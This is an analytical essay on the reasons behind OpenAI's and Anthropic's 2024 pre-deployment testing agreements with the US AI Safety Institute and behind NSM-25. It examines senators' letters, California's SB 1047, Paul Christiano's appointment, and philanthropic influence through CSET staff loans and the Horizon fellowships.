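The British deal may be linked to privately funded advocacy. Two people with knowledge of the Downing Street meeting told TIME that Sunak asked the executives why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. This sounds like a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that the centre had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. If it was the same statement, the centre helped create the occasion for the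 first access deal.

The link is uncertain. The centre published its statement only at the end of May, so Sunak may have learned of it early, or TIME's sources may have conflated two events. The statement also contained no request for government testing, and it was part of a public campaign rather than quiet advocacy.

### The companies' own reasons

In July 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the White House that outsiders would red-team their models, and NIST said the new tests would build on those commitments. Sixteen companies eventually made the commitments, but only these two signed testing agreements in August 2024, so they must have had further reasons for going first.

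Anthropic had explained its reasons before it signed. In January 2024 Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, called for ample funding for the American institute, according to Axios (2024). In March the company made a longer case in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (Anthropic, 2024), saying that its own safety tests were not enough because they relied on decisions by a single private company. It promised to try out assessments of its models by contractors and "government partners".

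Some of Anthropic's arguments for testing were about public safety, such as the point that only certain governments can test for abilities that involve classified knowledge. Others were closer to self-interest. Anthropic thought trusted tests would give people more confidence in AI, and it worried that a major accident would lead to hasty rules that were stifling and ineffective. It also expected that some form of outside testing would eventually become a legal requirement, which gave it a good reason to help develop the tests while they were still voluntary. Anthropic admitted that it was "not an impartial actor" on the related question of how to treat models that anyone can download, since it mainly sells models that it keeps private.

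Anthropic wrote this five months before signing, so it was not a justification made up afterwards. Clark did have doubts about whether testing before release would work, telling Politico in April 2024 that it was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement", as Haven recounts. In September 2025 he gave a House committee a practical reason for the agreement: his company's national security expertise was "limited relative to the federal government" (Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*). He also asked Congress to authorise the institute permanently.

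OpenAI's reasons were vaguer. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the institute had a critical role in "defining U.S. leadership in responsibly developing artificial intelligence" (Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024)). Altman wrote that "for many reasons" it was important for testing to happen at the national level, but he did not list them (quoted in full in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*).

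Altman was a little clearer two years later, when he confirmed in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the Trump administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". He expected work with the American and British institutes to become more important as models became more capable. These remarks are weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted in 2024, when its models were much less capable and it was under pressure from several sides.

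Both companies were also getting useful testing for free. TIME noted that, from one angle, the British institute could look like a "taxpayer-funded helper" to very rich companies. So could the American institute, whose staff later found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent at no charge to OpenAI.

### Five senators write to OpenAI

On 22 July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions about safety and OpenAI's treatment of its staff. In the ninth they asked whether OpenAI would commit to giving government agencies its next foundation model "for pre-deployment testing, review, analysis, and assessment" (U.S. Senate (2024)). Anthropic received no such direct request. The senators wanted OpenAI's answers by 13 August.

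The letter followed months of criticism. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future superintelligent systems, had resigned within hours of each other. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Reports soon followed that OpenAI had disbanded their team. In the letter, the senators also asked about agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company.

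About ten days after the letter, Altman announced that OpenAI was working with the institute on an agreement to provide early access to its next model. By then, Kwon had replied to the senators and cited the partnership with the institute as one of the company's safety measures, according to VentureBeat's *Next OpenAI model will first undergo safety checks by U.S. government*.

This is better evidence than timing alone, because the senators asked for a particular commitment and OpenAI pointed to its work with the institute in reply. But OpenAI and the institute were already negotiating when Altman announced the agreement, and ten days is a short time to start talks from nothing. The senators may have hurried OpenAI, or may only have given it a reason to make the talks public.

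### The California bill

Many people at the time connected the agreements with SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers to have safety and security protocols, which the state's attorney general would have enforced. It would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models and penalized companies that broke the law.

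The dates are close. OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing the bill on 21 August 2024. The State Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the State Senate gave final approval on 29 August, the same day NIST announced the agreements. Jackson read Altman's remark about the "national level" as a dig at the bill. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) mentioned the bill as part of a wider push for regulation, but reported no causal connection between it and the agreements.

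Jackson's reading of the remark is plausible, because OpenAI had made the same argument in a letter to Wiener a week earlier. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with other countries. It named the institute among the federal bodies with the right expertise, and warned that states would compete with those bodies for scarce staff. It also mentioned its support for the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill in Congress that would give the institute legislative backing. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). That was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks, but its main complaint was about who would regulate frontier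 models.

A working agreement with a federal tester would have strengthened this argument, but OpenAI did not mention the agreement in its letter, although Altman had announced the talks about three weeks earlier. If the company was signing mainly to defeat the bill, the letter was an obvious place to bring it up.

The bill also does not easily explain the other companies' behaviour. Google and Meta had written to California lawmakers with concerns about SB 1047, but neither signed an agreement with the institute that August. Anthropic did sign, even though Amodei had told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. After Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, OpenAI gave the institute early access to o1. The bill may have made an agreement more attractive to OpenAI and very likely influenced how Altman presented it, but there is no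 direct evidence that it caused either company to sign.

### The people who ran the institute

A company is more likely to hand over an unreleased model if it thinks the testers are competent. Clark praised the institute's "wide expertise" when the agreements were announced, though the institute was less than a year old and had not yet published a test of its own.

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House's National Economic Council. In April 2024 Raimondo added five more leaders, whom she called "the best in their fields", according to FedScoop. Among them was Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety (NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

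Christiano had led work on language model alignment, which tries to make models do what people intend, at OpenAI, one of the two companies. He was a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and started a project to test frontier models independently of their developers, the kind of work the institute was planning. That project is now part of METR, according to a copy of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*.

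Christiano's appointment was controversial before Raimondo announced it. In March, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would damage the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed his hiring through without telling staff.

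The story relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". VentureBeat did not say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. Still, the worry was reasonable, since NIST depends on a reputation for neutral measurement and Christiano was known for his concern about AI catastrophe.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on weapons risks that the 2023 order required. He also welcomed quick hiring, because the order's deadlines were tight. But he understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks, and said it would be a shame if the appointment drove good scientists away.

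Members of Congress had raised a related objection in December 2023, when Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee complained to NIST that it had not announced a competitive process for planned research grants connected with the institute. RAND was one possible recipient. The complaint was about how NIST chose its outside partners, which mattered regardless of what those partners believed about AI.

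Christiano's experience could have reassured the companies, particularly OpenAI, but Clark and Kwon did not mention him when they explained the agreements. His appointment shows that the AI safety movement's concerns were represented at the institute four months before it signed the agreements.

### Why the White House wrote NSM-25

NSM-25 exists largely because of the 2023 order. Jake Sullivan and Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, were responsible for overseeing the draft.

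The order's instruction concerned the government's own uses of AI and the threat from adversaries, so it does not fully explain section 3.3, on testing commercial models. That section most likely came from work the administration had already begun. The institute had announced its agreements eight weeks before Biden signed NSM-25, and the 2023 order had told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI could help with nuclear and other weapons. The memorandum gave these efforts a common structure.

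In March 2024, Anthropic urged the government to develop tests for abilities relevant to national security, and said that only certain governments could carry out some of them because the subject was classified. In the memorandum, Biden likewise gave the classified tests to the NSA and the Energy Department. But anyone who knew how the United States handles nuclear secrets would probably have divided the work the same way, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the memorandum.

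Competition with China explains more of the rest, including the provisions on espionage, energy and faster military adoption. Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication critical of Biden's approach, argued that his AI policy began in fear of the technology and only later took China seriously as a competitor. That fairly describes the difference in emphasis between the 2023 order and NSM-25, but it leaves out the limits on advanced chip exports to China. The administration introduced those in October 2022, a year before the order and shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. NSM-25 therefore continued a concern with China that predated most of Biden's work on AI safety.

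### How Matheny recruited Buchanan

Semafor called Ben Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner. In April 2026 the Examiner published an account of how he joined the White House, based on documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

Jason Matheny, who later became head of RAND, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. In that period he recruited Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to help with AI policy. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, and Buchanan ran its research on AI and cybersecurity.

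He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a federal agency borrow staff from universities, some non-profits and other levels of government. Borrowed staff work for the government for a limited time while keeping their jobs with the outside employer, which usually continues to pay them. The government can reimburse the employer for some or all of the cost. The act helps agencies find specialists who might not give up a university post for a temporary job in Washington.

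While Buchanan worked at the White House, Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, therefore paid for his work there. Open Philanthropy was almost the only funder of CSET, the centre he came from, giving it $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021.

Senator Ted Cruz objected to such arrangements in a series of letters to federal agencies in 2024. He wrote that there were "reasonable concerns" that borrowed AI staff were shaping policy to benefit "their organizations' funders and not the American people". He also accused large AI companies of influencing the administration "from the inside". The Examiner added that Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration, and that Anthropic later urged Trump to keep restrictions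 on chip exports.

Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same act to hire AI experts. CSET had told Politico in 2023 that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations.

The documents show that Matheny hired someone he knew from an organisation with a single dominant funder, but not that the funder told either man what to do. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such support can still give a donor influence, because a policy centre with $97 million can train and promote many more experts than one without it, and a White House that needs specialists is likely to hire some of them.

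The documents also contain little about NSM-25. Matheny left the White House 28 months before Biden signed it, so he was not one of the officials who completed it. Buchanan probably worked on the memorandum, since he was an AI adviser, but his statement to the Examiner did not mention it. He said only that he had spent his career trying to ensure that the United States leads the world in AI and that the technology is "safe, secure, and trustworthy". NSM-25 has almost the same goal, in almost the same words, but so did other Biden policies, and the 2023 order has that phrase in its title. The similarity is evidence that he shared the administration's aims, but it doesn't establish which parts of the memorandum, if any, he wrote.

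### The Horizon fellowships

Critics have also looked at the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a possible source of outside influence. The non-profit places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy started the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Horizon then became a separate organisation with other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023)). Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not tell Politico how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

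Fellows receive about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. They then talk to potential host offices, and if both sides agree, Horizon funds a placement of one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Horizon paid its fellows itself, whereas the government reimbursed Georgetown.

In October 2023 Politico found current and former fellows in these places:

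- the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, and of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license advanced AI;
- the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee;
- the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State;
- think tanks, including RAND and CSET.

The list does not include the Commerce Department, which signed the testing agreements, or the White House, which wrote NSM-25. All three departments on the list later received tasks under the memorandum, but a fellow in any of them may have worked on something else. Politico and the Chronicle published their articles in 2023, before the agreements or the memorandum existed, so the articles cannot show whether a fellow worked on either in 2024. Neither article identifies a fellow who worked on the 2023 order.

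The critics' case is strongest for the fellows in Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests. He argued that the AI industry was in effect "inserting its staffers into Congress", given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, thought Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide its connection to the fellows and called for full disclosure.

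Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that a focus on catastrophe would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write an earlier White House document on AI and civil rights, feared that lawmakers would not know about the conflicts of interest behind the advice they received.

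Zwetsloot replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Horizon had a policy of refusing money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He denied that money was the motive, and argued that rules on frontier models would mostly burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

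An early document weakens the claim about selection. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's web page no longer had this language by October 2023. The programme probably never selected strictly on belief, but its founding funder hoped to attract people with similar concerns.

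The offices that hosted fellows said that senators and senior staff made the decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said that his fellow always worked under supervision, and Young's said that his had only a limited role in AI policy. Most congressional offices do work this way, although such answers are predictable. A fellow can still have considerable influence as the only person in the room who understands a technical question, and that understanding is a large part of what Horizon offers. Zwetsloot himself said that government should have this expertise permanently and that fellowships were not a long-term solution.

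### Claims of credit

Horizon has been modest about its results. When the Chronicle asked Zwetsloot for highlights of the first year, he chose a fellow who had helped to run a federal programme of free COVID tests and masks. He expected most of the other benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term". The Department of Health and Human Services could confirm the fellow's role, but the other benefits would be hard to check because they consist of officials making better-informed decisions over many years.

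Claims about testing are easier to check when companies and governments both describe the same event. The British institute's early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 is well established because Anthropic and OpenAI reported it in their documents. TIME's report that the institute also tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release relies on three anonymous sources. Clark's claim that Anthropic's agreement was "key" to the government's understanding of AI is harder to assess. The agreement gave officials access to models they could not otherwise have tested, but the officials are best placed to say how much they learned.

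Some advocates avoid credit. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of philanthropic organisations founded by eBay's creator. According to Politico, he told them he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked them to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said he made the request because the plan was not final.

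The date and subject match those of the unsigned licensing memo that proposed using the Defense Production Act to collect reports from AI companies, so Alstott is its most likely author. His plan reached dozens of congressional offices without anyone publicly claiming to have written it, so an organisation's silence about NSM-25 or the testing agreements would not prove that it had no part in them.
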